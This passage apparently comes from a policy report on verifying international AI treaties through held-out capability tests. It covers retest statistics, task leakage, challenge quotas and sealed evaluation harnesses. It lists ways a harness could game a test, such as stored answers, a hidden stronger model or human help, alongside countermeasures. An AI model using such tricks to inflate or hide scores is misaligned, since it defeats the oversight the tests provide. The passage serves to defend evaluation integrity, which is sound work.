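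With unlimited retests, a persistent rival could get the result it wants by chance. Suppose a model's true rate is 44%, and it has to score under 46% on 430 tasks each time. It will pass four times in five, so the probability that it fails at least one of five separate retests is 67%. The parties should pool the results of repeated tests, so that each new run adds to the evidence instead of giving the rival another try.

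Retests also use up held-out tasks. A pool of 2,000 is enough for four retests of 430, and the tasks become less secret with each use. ARC Prize tells developers not to expect repeated rounds of testing and feedback, because its benchmark is not a development tool. It also monitors the difference between public and semi-private scores, since a shrinking difference may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked. Treaty inspectors could compare practice and held-out scores in the same way.

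Outside contributors could supply new tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme that NIST announced in July 2026. Researchers contribute datasets that model developers can't see, and NIST tests leading models on them. A treaty body would need contributors from several countries, or one side would suspect that the other's developers had already seen the tasks.

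Each party might get two challenges a year and get a challenge back if the retest confirms its claim. This quota would discourage careless accusations without limiting a party that keeps finding real violations. But if the quota is small, a state with several dangerous models could hope that its rival runs out of challenges.

### Reproducing a result without revealing the method

A rival may refuse to hand over a configuration that contains its best hacking techniques. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that compliance tests could report only yes or no, which would reveal very little. International staff could run a sealed configuration inside a secure facility and announce only whether it crossed the threshold.

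The tested party would then have to trust a result it couldn't examine. The sealed harness might contain the answers, call a better model, or let a human expert help. Cutting the facility's outside connections would prevent remote help, and fresh held-out tasks would make stored answers useless, but the harness could still contain a second, stronger model. Someone therefore has to inspect it, ideally reviewers whom both parties accept and who may report only whether the configuration followed the rules.

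Another check is to replace the tested model with a much weaker one and run the same configuration. If the score hardly changes, the harness accounts for most of it. The reviewers can publish this result without describing the method.

If the challenger won't show its method even to neutral reviewers, the result shouldn't count against the tested party. The challenger can still use the result privately to decide where to look, and may find an equally effective method that is less sensitive to disclose.

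### When to stop

The agreement also has to define when a case ends. The simplest rule allows one held-out run, plus one extension with new tasks if the first result doesn't prove either side's case. The panel then pools the results of both runs and applies the burden of proof. The parties would have to agree on the size of both runs beforehand and adjust the cut-off to account for testing the data twice. Otherwise, the extension would raise the chance of a wrong verdict.

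The result would then stand until a fixed expiry date, perhaps six months later. A party could reopen the case earlier only with new evidence, such as a published technique that has raised the scores of similar models, or testimony from one of the developer's engineers. More effort with the same methods wouldn't count as new evidence.
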